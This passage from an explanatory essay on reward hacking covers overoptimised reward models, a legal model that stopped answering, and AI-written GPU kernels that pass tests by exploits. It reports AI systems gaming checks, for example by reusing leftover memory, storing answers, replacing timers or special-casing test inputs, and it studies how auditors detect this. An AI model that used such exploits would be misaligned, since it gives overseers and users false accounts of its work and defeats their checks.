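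They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, they searched up to 8,192 answers. With the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, a line in ln M explained 99.0%, and a line in M explained 57%. The peak gain rose slowly with extra data, since √(ln M) is only 40% larger at 300,000 comparisons than at 600.

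Under the theory, it is also best to let KL grow in line with ln(pM). For best-of-n, ten times as much data then supports choosing from about ten times as many candidates. An auditor who knew how much data went into a score could use this as a rough warning about searches over very many candidates. But the experiments did not test this rule about where the peak falls. They tested the peak's height, and Aouad and colleagues used the gold score to locate each peak.

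*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing n or how strongly a random selection should favour high scores. HedgeTune finds the point of highest true quality, but it too requires a sample of answers with both their scores and their true quality.

The paper also states a theorem that would make this point easy to find, but the theorem is too general. According to the theorem, as n grows, average true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, whatever the relationship between score and quality. This holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose that answers in the top 0.1% by score are good, the rest of the top 10% are exploits, the next 40% are good and the bottom half are bad. The chance of selecting a good answer rises from 40% with one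 draw to 61% with three, falls to 5% at n = 45, then recovers to 63% at n = 1,000. A company that stopped searching at the first decline would miss any breakthroughs that scored higher than the exploits.

### Choosing actions for a robot

Most of these experiments score text. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, scored short sequences of robot movements, which are closer to plans. A model proposed up to 75 sequences at a time for tasks such as putting an apple on a plate without touching a nearby hand. A simulator predicted each sequence's result, and a simulated robot carried out the one with the best predicted mix of progress and safety. The researchers deliberately added errors to this simulator and used an accurate copy as the better measure of quality.

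Across 60 cases, a wider search still helped on average, but much less than it should have:

| Predicting simulator | Sequences compared | Completed safely | Broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None needed | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| With errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

In some tasks, searching through more sequences made the results worse. When the simulator had the wrong object positions, a robot handing over a soda completed the task safely in 5 of 10 attempts when choosing from 5 sequences, and in 1 of 10 when choosing from 75. In a frying-pan task, the average predicted reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 over the same range, while the accurate reward of the chosen movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Khattar and colleagues chose these tasks because they showed the effect strongly, so they are not typical.

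The predicted reward rose in these tasks just as it would have in a successful search. The researchers also tried a filter that rejected every movement predicted to break a safety rule. Unsafe movements got through in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75, because a wider search found more movements that were unsafe but looked safe. They conclude that no rule based on the simulator's predictions could catch these movements.

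That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A filter on predicted violations cannot catch them, but the researchers did not test whether flagging unusually high scores would. They did test a softer selection rule that uses only the simulator's predictions and chooses at random but favours high scores. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, the best setting of this rule lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The rule helped less with position errors, and no single setting was best in every case.

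### Legal answers that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B to earn a score for sounding like a lawyer. The score rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but not correctness. Its accuracy on 320 yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%.

Most of the fall came from missing answers. The model had been told to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the share of responses that did so fell from 90% to 11%. The score kept rising with length up to about 308 words, but responses were limited to 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words, and training filled that space with legal prose. The model may have run out of room for the final line, or it may have learned to avoid committing to an answer. The experiment used a single training run and cannot distinguish these explanations.

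An auditor watching the score would have seen steady progress while answers on a smaller test got worse. Early in training, between steps 15 and 30, the score rose by less than 0.01 and the number of correct answers fell from 42 to 37 out of 84. By step 45, only 28 answers were correct.

The researchers had also built a diagnostic, the Confidence Theater Score, to measure how lawyerly a response looked. But it relied on the same features as the training score, and mostly on length. After training, almost every response scored near the maximum, so the diagnostic no longer helped identify which ones were right. All 12 case names in the trained model's responses also passed a check on citation format, but that check could not establish whether the cases existed.

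Even the measure of true quality logged during training gave little warning. It was +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, so a model that guesses and a model that never answers both average about zero. Judging from the accuracy figures, its average would have dropped only from about 0.10 to 0.04. Response length was a clearer sign, rising from 136 tokens to an average of 250 in the second half of training, just below the limit. An auditor could have noticed this without knowing any of the correct answers, and would then have had a reason to read some responses.

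Optimising a prompt can have similar effects without changing the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares optimisation through a model's weights, through selection among its outputs and through its prompts. In one working system that identifies defects, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before. The size of the jump might have made an auditor suspicious, and the auditor could have read the prompt, but confirming that the system had not improved still required the separate measure of precision.

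### Distance and disagreement as warning signs

An auditor without a better measure could ask how unusual an output is. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) did this with a reward model's internal representation of each response, a list of numbers x. If ordinary responses have average μ and covariance matrix Σ, the Mahalanobis distance of a response is

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

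The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response is from the average, in standard deviations, adjusted for features that vary together. Responses that exploited the reward model were consistently distant, while normal responses from the trained model stayed close to the ordinary ones. Computing the distance requires no measure of true quality, but GPT-4 had to identify the exploits before anyone could know the distance was informative. The exploits were also compared with normal responses, and an unusually good response might be distant too.

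*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to best-of-n selection. It trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and lowers the score of any response whose features that model predicts poorly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while accuracy with the lowered scores kept improving. This is evidence for discounting unusual outputs in a task where correct solutions look fairly ordinary.

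Distance is a poor guide when it has little to do with the score's errors. Wahi gives the example of a score that is too high by the same amount for every output. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so even a very wide search does no harm. But a small change in behaviour can do a lot of harm if it makes an already common exploit slightly more common.

Disagreement among several reward models is another possible warning sign. If one model overrates an answer because of an error the others don't share, they will probably score it lower. But if they all learned the same mistake from the same data, their scores will agree. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) used the ensemble method from that study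 as a baseline for training a language model and found only a limited improvement in true reward.

Liu and colleagues proposed preparing for the worst true reward that is consistent with the score. Suppose the score and the true reward each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over ordinary behaviour, and their correlation there is r. If the optimised system's average score is P, its average true reward is at least

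r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

The χ² divergence is another measure of distance from ordinary behaviour. For best-of-n it equals (n − 1)² ÷ (2n − 1). Applying the formula to bell-shaped scores gives:

| Plans compared (n) | Average score of the winner | Guaranteed true value, r = 0.8 | Guaranteed true value, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.41 | −0.42 |
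| 30 | 2.04 | −0.27 | −1.73 |

These are worst cases, and the true value could keep rising. But an auditor could use the score, the width of the search and r to calculate where the guarantee starts to shrink, and could estimate r from plans whose results the company already knows. The supply-chain manufacturer has such results for its ordinary redesigns.

Liu and colleagues trained systems to maximise this guarantee in five settings, including traffic control and glucose monitoring, with five training runs in each. Their systems had better worst-case results than those trained with an earlier method that also penalised distance from ordinary behaviour. However, the guarantee does not cover behaviour that never occurs in the reference data, such as using a radically new supply network, because the true reward there could be anything.

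### Errors that do no harm

A score can contain many errors without misleading the system trained on it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed which answers become more likely during reinforcement learning. In their simplest case, the push that training gives an answer at any moment is the answer's current probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average. Errors on answers that score below average are usually harmless, because training makes those answers rarer anyway. Errors on very rare answers also have little effect, at least for a limited time. A wide best-of-n search, however, can find a rare overrated answer and choose it at once.

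Some scoring errors can help training. Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer 10% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0.8 and 1, and every other answer gets −1, so the average reward is −0.8. Training pushes the model towards an answer in proportion to the answer's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. That push is 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 for the mediocre answer and 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018 for the excellent one. The model therefore moves towards the mediocre answer about nine times as fast, and can then stay there for a very long time. A score that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 prevents this. The benefit is specific to gradual training. In best-of-n selection, underrating an answer can never improve the choice if the other scores are right.

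Shang and colleagues tested the idea by training four language models against each of 13 reward models. They adjusted the usual accuracy measure to ignore mistakes among low-scoring answers. The adjusted measure was generally better at predicting which reward models would produce the most improvement, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Auditors therefore can't rely on a score's accuracy on ordinary comparisons to predict how it will behave when someone optimises it.

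### The better measure is also a proxy

In most of these experiments, the "true" quality is a score from another model. If the gold model and a small reward model both overrate confident answers, more confidence will look like real improvement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between the labels and what people want. School mathematics and yes-or-no legal questions have firmer answers, but they cover only a small part of what someone might want from a plan.

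The outputs are also short. Aouad and colleagues limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and Khattar and colleagues' simulator predicted only five control steps ahead. Decisions about a supply network have consequences for years, and a mistake in one part of the network can affect the rest.

The curves show averages over many searches, so they are better evidence about how widely to search than about which plans to flag. If real quality declines as the search widens, then for some prompts the higher-scoring answers near the top must be worse on average than slightly lower-scoring ones. But the curves do not show how many of the top answers are exploits and how many are exceptionally good, which an auditor would want to know when judging a particular plan.

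Gao and colleagues also thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

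## Tests where the best honest result is known

Programs for graphics chips, or GPUs, are the clearest test of whether an extreme score is a warning sign, because their speed can be checked against a physical limit. Unlike a second model that grades quality, this limit can't share the score's errors. Chip makers publish how many operations a chip can carry out per second and how fast it can move data, so an engineer can work out the shortest time in which it could finish a given calculation. If a program appears to finish sooner, either the timing is wrong or the program did less work than the engineer assumed.

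These programs are called kernels, and each runs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices. Fast kernels save AI companies money and electricity. Because few people can write them, many groups now have language models do it. The usual test is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks from the Scaling Intelligence Lab at Stanford University. In each task, a model is given a calculation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and has to write a kernel that produces the same output faster. The test code runs both versions on random inputs, compares the outputs and times them. The score U is the measured speed-up, and the true value V is the speed-up a user would get in real work.

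### The shortest possible time

Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a post about a revised version of the tasks, works out the limit for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an Nvidia H100 chip. With N as 4096, the result has N² entries, and each takes about N multiplications and N additions, so the whole calculation takes about 2N³ operations. The chip must also read two matrices from memory and write one back, at two bytes per number.

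- Arithmetic: 2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion operations, at 990 trillion per second, take about 0.138 milliseconds (ms).
- Memory: 3 × 4096² × 2 ≈ 100 million bytes, at 3.35 trillion per second, take about 0.03 ms.

The chip can do both at once, so the limit is the larger figure, 0.138 ms. A faster reading means something is wrong. The estimate assumes perfect use of the chip and no delay in starting the kernel, so most good kernels take longer. The lab therefore advises a closer look at any that even come close to the limit.

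Dividing PyTorch's time by this hardware limit gives the largest possible speed-up. If PyTorch takes 0.2 ms, no honest kernel can be more than about 1.4 times as fast. If an inefficient PyTorch version takes 14 ms, an honest kernel could be 100 times as fast. The size of a speed-up is therefore a poor guide to whether it is possible. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) compared kernels' speed-ups over PyTorch with their remaining distance from the hardware limit on 235 tasks taken from 124 AI models, and found almost no correlation (0.10, on logarithmic scales). Some kernels were 10 times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than 10 times as long as the limit.

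### The Sakana AI case

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its chips. *The AI CUDA Engineer* describes how the system first translated a PyTorch calculation into a kernel and compared its output with the original's. Language models then repeatedly revised and recombined earlier kernels in an evolutionary search for faster ones. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times for common operations.

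People outside the company soon tried the kernels and found that one with a claimed 150-fold speed-up was three times slower than the PyTorch version, so its score was about 450 times too high. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana then said the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, likened this to marking its own homework.

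The Scaling Intelligence Lab describes a common exploit. The test code runs the PyTorch version and leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory. A kernel that does nothing then receives the same stretch of memory for its output, and the test code finds the correct answer there. The kernel passes and takes almost no time, so a search for fast kernels favours it.

In September 2025 Sakana's researchers published a new system and a stricter set of tests in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They first ran the system on 200 of the original KernelBench tasks, where its average speed-up was 3.13 times. After they removed the tasks with known loopholes, the average fell to 1.49. Removing those tasks also removed any honest gains on them, so the drop doesn't measure exactly how much of the 3.13 was false. But some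 kernels had passed the original checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

In early runs on one task, the coding agents in *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) sometimes reported speed-ups above 1,000 times. Their kernels could store the answer from the first run and return it in later ones, which satisfied the correctness check. *Case Study* (2026), by Wafer, a company that builds kernel-writing agents, describes a kernel with a speed-up of 104 times that was reading garbage from memory. The kernel passed every check until Wafer added one for whether results were repeatable.

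These cases show that extreme speed-ups are sometimes false. But people publicise them because they are extreme, so they can't show what share of exploits produce such large speed-ups. To estimate that share, someone has to examine kernels with ordinary-looking speed-ups too.

### What KernelBench changed

The tasks were partly at fault. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reused the benchmark for its own study, *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), and removed 45 tasks that failed its quality filters. Some had outputs so close to zero that a wrong answer could pass as a rounding error. Others had the same output whatever the inputs. For example, one task averaged a softmax, a function that turns n numbers into n positive fractions that add up to 1. Their average is always 1/n, so a kernel can return it without calculating anything.

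The Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired most of the faulty tasks and replaced a few, but kept some that METR had rejected because similar calculations occur in real use. It also made many tasks larger, because dozens had taken only microseconds and the delay in starting a kernel could outweigh the calculation time. The running time of one simple task rose from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. The lab also added more varied random inputs, which makes it harder for a kernel to pass by working only on typical numbers. It still recommends that people inspect any kernel with a high score, because models keep finding new exploits after developers fix the old ones.

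The evaluation code in KernelBench's repository now includes an "excessive speedup" check, which by default flags any kernel that appears to be more than 10 times as fast as the PyTorch version. The check is easy to apply because it doesn't require a hardware limit for each task. But the same threshold is too high for some tasks and too low for others. In the matrix example, where PyTorch takes 0.2 ms, a false speed-up of 5 times would pass even though it is physically impossible. An honest speed-up of 12 times over the clumsy version would trigger the check, though this error would only lead to an unnecessary review.

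A human expert's result can also serve as a reference point. GSO, which tests models on speeding up real software, counts a task as solved if the model's change achieves at least 95% of the expert's speed-up and the program still works correctly. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were exploits that the correctness tests had missed. As with any best known result, though, an honest attempt could beat the expert's.

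### Why the ceiling rarely caught anything

In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) tested how much it helps to know the physical limit on speed. They had three OpenAI models write kernels for 59 KernelBench tasks, with 40 attempts per task. They calculated the shortest possible time for each task and flagged any kernel whose runtime was more than 10% below it, a margin that allowed for measurement noise. In the matrix example, the cut-off would be about 0.124 ms.

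A language model then read the code of the attempts, whether or not they had broken the limit. It had the PyTorch version for comparison, and a report listing the operations and data movement the task should require. It labelled each attempt as sound, slightly flawed or an exploit. A separate program looked for attempts that contained no new kernel and only called existing library functions.

The ceiling check rarely flagged a kernel, and the researchers concluded that most exploits weren't fast enough to break the limit. Their averages help to explain why. If every kernel ran at its physical limit, the geometric mean speed-up over PyTorch would be 7.46 times. The check flags a kernel only if it beats the limit by more than 10%, so the typical cut-off is a speed-up of about 7.46 ÷ 0.9 = 8.3 times. The fastest acceptable kernels from all the runs had a geometric mean speed-up of 3.91 times.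 On a typical task, a false result could therefore show twice the speed-up of the best honest work and still pass.

Honest kernels usually run well below the chip's top speed, and so do many exploits. A kernel that skips half the work and runs at half the top speed takes as long as the full job would at top speed. Many of the exploits did only part of the work. Some left out a step, such as adding a set of constants. Some calculated only part of the output and filled the rest with zeros, and others replaced a complicated function with a simple one that happened to fit the test inputs.

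These ordinary-looking exploits changed the results substantially. In the setup with the highest average, GPT-5.2 wrote kernels in a compact language the researchers had designed. Its average speed-up was 2.85 times with filtering and 5.34 times without. Both are below the physical limit of 7.46, so an auditor who compared the average with that limit would have seen nothing wrong.

The researchers applied all the checks after the runs had finished, so the models could not have learned to stay just under the ceiling.

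Each attempt could build on earlier ones, and once a model had found a shortcut, it tended to keep using it. GPT-5.2, the strongest model, was also much more likely to return a stored or constant answer. The reviewing model found 104 to 139 such attempts in each GPT-5.2 setup and few in the weaker models' setups. The researchers suggest that building a stored answer that passes the tests takes more skill.

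The researchers excluded library-only attempts because they wanted to measure how well models write new kernels. Allowing these attempts would have raised one GPT-5-mini average from 1.27 to 2.28, and many of them were correct and really faster. A company that only wanted faster software would have welcomed those, so the same result can count as an exploit or a success depending on the goal.

They also tried telling GPT-5-mini not to cheat. Across its four setups, library-only attempts fell from 536 to 95, but exploits rose from 97 to 126. In the setup with the most exploits, they rose from 50 to 95, while in two others they fell. Each setup was repeated only once, so the results can't show that the instructions caused the rise, but they give little reason to rely on instructions alone. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* describes similar rules, included in every agent's prompt, as necessary.

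Hari and colleagues had a language model review Sakana's published kernels for the same 59 tasks. For each task, the model started with the fastest kernel Sakana had marked as correct and moved to slower ones until it found one it accepted. It read 450 kernels and accepted one for each of 52 tasks. Those 52 kernels had an average speed-up of 1.13 times.

The filtered averages depend on the judgement of the reviewing model, which can miss exploits or reject honest work. They are more reliable as evidence that many exploits looked physically possible than as a measure of the exact honest speed-up.

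### Which exploits can a ceiling catch?

Lin and colleagues counted the exploits that AI agents submitted on their 235 tasks. They rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, based on automatic checks and a language model's reading of the code.

| Type of exploit | Submissions rejected | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4% |
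| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a separate queue that the timer didn't cover | 100 | 2.5% |
| Storing a correct answer and returning it during the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other types | 29 | 0.7% |

The most common exploit is hard to catch with a ceiling on speed. A kernel that does every step in lower precision really is faster, so its runtime can match a well-written kernel's. Its rounding errors can reveal the exploit, so Lin and colleagues tightened the limit on errors in the output.

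Replacing the timer can produce any reading. A reading of almost zero would be impossibly fast, but one slightly above the minimum possible time would not. *CANN Bench* (2026), which measures kernels against the limits of Huawei's Ascend chips, notes that a score is meaningful only if the outputs and times come from the submitted kernel. Its test code therefore protects the timing functions and rejects a run if they can no longer be trusted. Lin and colleagues check whether anything has replaced the timing functions, and they give the kernel new inputs on every run to make stored answers harder to reuse.

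Developers often add such checks only after an exploit has appeared. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) notes in a survey table that the developers of CUDA-L1, a system that trains a model to write kernels, added checks on timing and postponed calculations after finding those loopholes during training. By contrast, a ceiling can catch an exploit that nobody understands yet, provided that the measured speed exceeds the ceiling.

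Lin and colleagues also built the ceiling into their score. If T is a kernel's runtime, B the runtime of a baseline and L the physical limit, the score is

S = 1 ÷ (1 + (T − L) ÷ (B − L))

A kernel that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. For example, if the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the limit is 50, a kernel that takes 75 scores 0.67. A reported time of 40 would score 1.25, which should be impossible. When a time falls below the limit, the researchers audit both the submission and the calculation of the limit, because either could be wrong. The median score of their accepted kernels was 0.732, so an exploit could make a typical kernel look much better without pushing its reported time below the limit.

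A public competition is a harder test, because entrants want to win and can read the evaluation code. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, added defences to three live contests for kernels on AMD chips, combining cautious physical limits, fixed rules and a language model used to find exploits. When the model flagged a new exploit with high confidence, they turned the finding into an automatic rule. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998).

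That is a large fall, but the study compares two periods and has no separate control group. Entrants may have changed for other reasons, and an exploit that nobody recognised wouldn't appear in either count. The study also measured the defences together, so the result doesn't show how much the physical limits contributed.

### When skipping the work is correct

KernelBench's problem 80 shows how an honest kernel could break the ceiling. The task has four steps:

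1. Multiply the input by a large matrix and add some constants.
2. Keep only the largest number in each row.
3. Subtract each row's average from the numbers in that row.
4. Apply GELU, a standard function that turns 0 into 0.

After step 2, each row contains a single number. The average of a single number is the number itself, so step 3 always gives zero, and step 4 leaves it at zero. The correct output is therefore all zeros for any ordinary input. A kernel can skip the matrix multiplication, write zeros and pass every test.

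Language models often found this shortcut. Hari and colleagues acknowledge that someone could call it a valid optimisation, but it isn't what the task was meant to test. They excluded problem 80 from their set of 59 tasks, along with another problem that allowed an unintended shortcut.

The output of problem 80 doesn't depend on its matrix multiplication, so a kernel can skip the multiplication and write zeros. That kernel would seem impossibly fast, because the ceiling counts the multiplication's operations and so applies only to kernels that carry them out. If a company were really running this calculation, the shortcut would save almost all the computing time. The company would also learn that part of its model did nothing, which might be more valuable than the faster kernel.

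An auditor can distinguish this shortcut from many exploits by checking whether the kernel gives the right output for every permitted input. The zeros in problem 80 pass that test, which can be proved in a few lines of algebra. A kernel that stores the answer to one test input fails when the input changes. Even a correct shortcut may not deserve credit in a benchmark of kernel writing, depending on what the benchmark's designers want to measure.

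The difficulty with Problem 80, an odd case, can also arise in useful calculations. The limit of 0.138 ms for the matrix example assumes the standard method of multiplication. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight. Using it once would reduce the multiplication time to 0.138 × 7/8 ≈ 0.121 ms, just below the 10% cut-off of 0.124 ms. The method also needs extra additions and data movement, so it might not be faster in practice, but a kernel that beat the supposed limit this way would be a real achievement.

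Wrong assumptions about numerical precision can also cause false alarms. The H100 does matrix arithmetic about twice as fast in 16-bit as in its fast 32-bit mode. If an auditor assumed the 32-bit mode, the limit in the matrix example would be about 0.28 ms, and an honest 16-bit kernel that took 0.2 ms would look impossible. Hari and colleagues let their models use lower precision, so they based the ceiling check on the faster 16-bit arithmetic. This avoids such false alarms but can let more exploits pass the check.

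Lin and colleagues calculate limits with a tool that uses the size of the data but not the values in it, so it can miss legitimate savings when values repeat or a calculation simplifies to a constant. Lin and colleagues also had language models attempt every candidate task in advance and dropped those with exploitable loopholes, but a company can't drop a real problem because it has an unexpectedly easy solution.

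Setting the time limit by counting only work that no method could avoid reduces false alarms. Any kernel for a general matrix multiplication has to read its inputs and write its output, which takes about 0.03 ms in the example. A clever method is a much less likely explanation for a time below 0.03 ms than for one of 0.12 ms. But with this lower limit, any exploit that takes between 0.03 and 0.138 ms would go undetected.

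The manufacturer faces the same choice with its ceiling of 45%. If the calculation assumes that every current delivery must still happen, a plan could legitimately exceed the ceiling by cutting trips that take goods to a warehouse and back for no reason. The auditor should therefore check for a mistaken assumption in the ceiling as well as a free route in the freight table. Even a correct ceiling would not catch a plan whose predicted 30% depended on the free route.

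### Tasks with no honest solution

An evaluator can remove most of this ambiguity by setting tasks that honest work can't pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, 2025) does this for programming. It takes tasks from two existing benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written instructions. For instance, the instructions might specify a function that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 + 2 to give 5. A program that follows the instructions will fail, so any program that passes must have violated them.

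In one version, they altered the expected answer in a single test, which a model could pass by writing a special case for that test. In the other, they added a test that required a different answer to the same input as an existing test. No ordinary program could pass both, so a model had to do something like edit the tests or make the program behave differently each time it ran.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, that had a single altered test. No honest solution can pass these tasks, so the pass rate is also the exploit rate.

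That rate doesn't apply to ordinary tasks, where a model can succeed honestly and may have less reason to look for a shortcut. A pass also doesn't prove that the model meant to deceive anyone. It may have assumed that the test was right and the instructions were out of date, as a human programmer sometimes would. The results show what a model does when it can't satisfy both the tests and the instructions, and how easily it can pass the tests with a bad solution.

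The manufacturer could try the same thing before trusting its planning software. It could ask the software for a network with a single warehouse that delivers to every customer by road within a day, when some of its customers are three days' drive apart. If the software returned a plan that passed all the company's checks, the auditor would know that the checks had failed to catch an impossible plan, and could look for the reason before anyone had to decide about a real one.

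## How reviewers tell a real gain from an exploit

A ceiling catches an exploit only if the exploit's score is impossible, so an auditor usually has to examine the flagged plan itself. Useful checks give different results depending on whether the gain is real.

### Measuring again

The auditor can measure the plan again, using a method whose errors are independent of the first method's. The supply-chain manufacturer could ask hauliers for binding quotes, or run the new network in one region for a month. The second result will probably be lower even if the gain is real, because a search favours plans whose first estimates were too high by chance.

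Suppose again that true values and errors both follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A plan that scores 4 without an exploit has an expected true value of 2, so it should score about 2 on a fresh measurement. A plan whose score comes entirely from an exploit has a true value of 0 and should score about 0. Both scores should fall, so an auditor who rejected every plan whose score fell would also reject about 95% of the exploit-free plans that scored 4.

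The size of the fall is more informative. If the new measurement also has an error with standard deviation 1, results for the exploit have mean 0 and variance 1. Results for the honest plan have mean 2 and variance 1.5, because honest plans that score 4 also differ in true value, with a variance of 0.5. Dividing the heights of the two curves at a fresh result w gives the odds of an exploit against an honest plan:

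√1.5 × e^((w − 2)²/3 − w²/2)

| Fresh result | Odds from one measurement | Odds from an average of four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6 to 1 for an exploit | 25 to 1 for an exploit |
| 1 | about even | 2 to 1 for an honest plan |
| 2 | 6 to 1 for an honest plan | 1,700 to 1 for an honest plan |

The auditor then multiplies these odds by the odds before the new measurement. If exploits outnumber honest plans ten to one among plans with this score, an exploit is still slightly more likely than an honest plan after one new measurement of 2. An average of 2 over four independent measurements makes an honest plan about 170 times as likely as an exploit.

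The expected fall depends on how accurate the first score was. If its error had a standard deviation of only 0.25, a plan with no exploit that scored 4 should score about 3.8 the second time, and a result of 2 would suggest an exploit. If the first score was very noisy, even a plan with no exploit should fall almost to the average, so the new measurement can't distinguish a lucky plan from an exploit, though it would still give the company a better figure for its budget.

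This check works only if the second estimate's errors are independent of the first's. If a second analyst uses the same freight table, with the same route entered as free, the exploit will score about 4 again, while the honest plan will fall to about 2 because its lucky errors don't recur. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the exploit was the better plan.

### Finding what supplies the gain

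An auditor can also undo parts of a plan, or change its assumptions, to see which ones the gain depends on. If the manufacturer's predicted saving drops from 60% to 7% when the free route is given an ordinary price, then 53 points depend on one entry in the freight table, which the auditor can check by calling the haulier. A gain that depends on one component can still be real, as with Bing's most profitable idea, which was a single change to its ad headlines.

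Much of the apparent success of AI-written kernels disappears under this kind of check. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had seven language models attempt each KernelBench task five times and kept the fastest correct kernel. Kernels from GPT-5.5, the best model, appeared to run 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch on average. But the standard comparison leaves off PyTorch's fast 32-bit mode, which can be turned on with one line of code. With that mode on and stricter correctness tests, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

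On tasks that chain several operations together, changing the PyTorch setting alone lowered GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88. The stricter tests lowered it only slightly more, to 0.85. Much of the original gain therefore came from comparing against PyTorch with its fast mode off. Someone who had never turned on that mode might have benefited from a kernel that used it, but could have had the same benefit by turning it on.

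Changing one thing at a time can miss a fault that occurs twice. If the freight table lists two routes as free, correcting only one may barely affect the predicted saving, because the software can send the goods by the other. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since a plan with 20 separable parts has more than a million. An auditor may have to correct whole groups of assumptions together, for example by replacing every freight price with one from another source.

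### Changing conditions that shouldn't matter

The largest speed-up in the study by Zhang and colleagues was 374-fold, on ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard test used only numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU doesn't change. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether the input had the exact dimensions used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. For any other dimensions, it ran a proper ReLU kernel.

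The stricter tests kept the same dimensions but also ran the kernels on inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The ReLU kernel failed on the negative numbers. Another GPT-5.5 kernel, which calculated GELU 8.5 times as fast as PyTorch, passed all four versions.

These tests also distinguished the ReLU exploit from a correct shortcut with a similarly extreme score. On a task whose output is always zero, like that of problem 80, GPT-5.5 achieved a speed-up of 235 times by writing zeros, which are the correct output for any input.

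The auditor has to decide which conditions a plan may depend on. Programmers often write a kernel for inputs of one size because the compiler can then produce faster code, so Zhang and colleagues didn't count this as cheating. The manufacturer's saving may reasonably depend on the price of diesel, but not on how a clerk has numbered the warehouses.

Failing a changed test doesn't prove that a kernel is an exploit. One GPT-5.5 kernel passed the standard test but failed on larger inputs because it calculated a variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, a well-known cause of rounding errors. A very strict test can also reject sound work. When the researchers allowed only a tenth as much numerical error, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the drop to rounding differences that arise when a kernel adds numbers in a different order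 from PyTorch. GPT-5.5's average speed-up on the tasks it still solved rose from 0.90 to 1.25, because many of the rejected kernels were slow.

Several tests can all miss the same error. Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI, wrote a kernel that was 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch at calculating an average prediction error. The kernel was supposed to compare each prediction with the target for its column, but it used the target for its row. The test averaged about a billion random entries, so the mistake barely changed the result. Multiplying all the inputs by the same number left the entries just as random, and the kernel passed all four tests.

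A two-row table is enough to expose the mistake. Suppose the predictions are 0 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 1 in the bottom row, and the targets are 1 for the first column and −1 for the second. The error for each entry is 1 minus the prediction times the target, or zero if that is negative. The correct errors are 1, 1, 0 and 2, which average 1. The kernel would calculate 1, 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.5.

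### Testing the explanation

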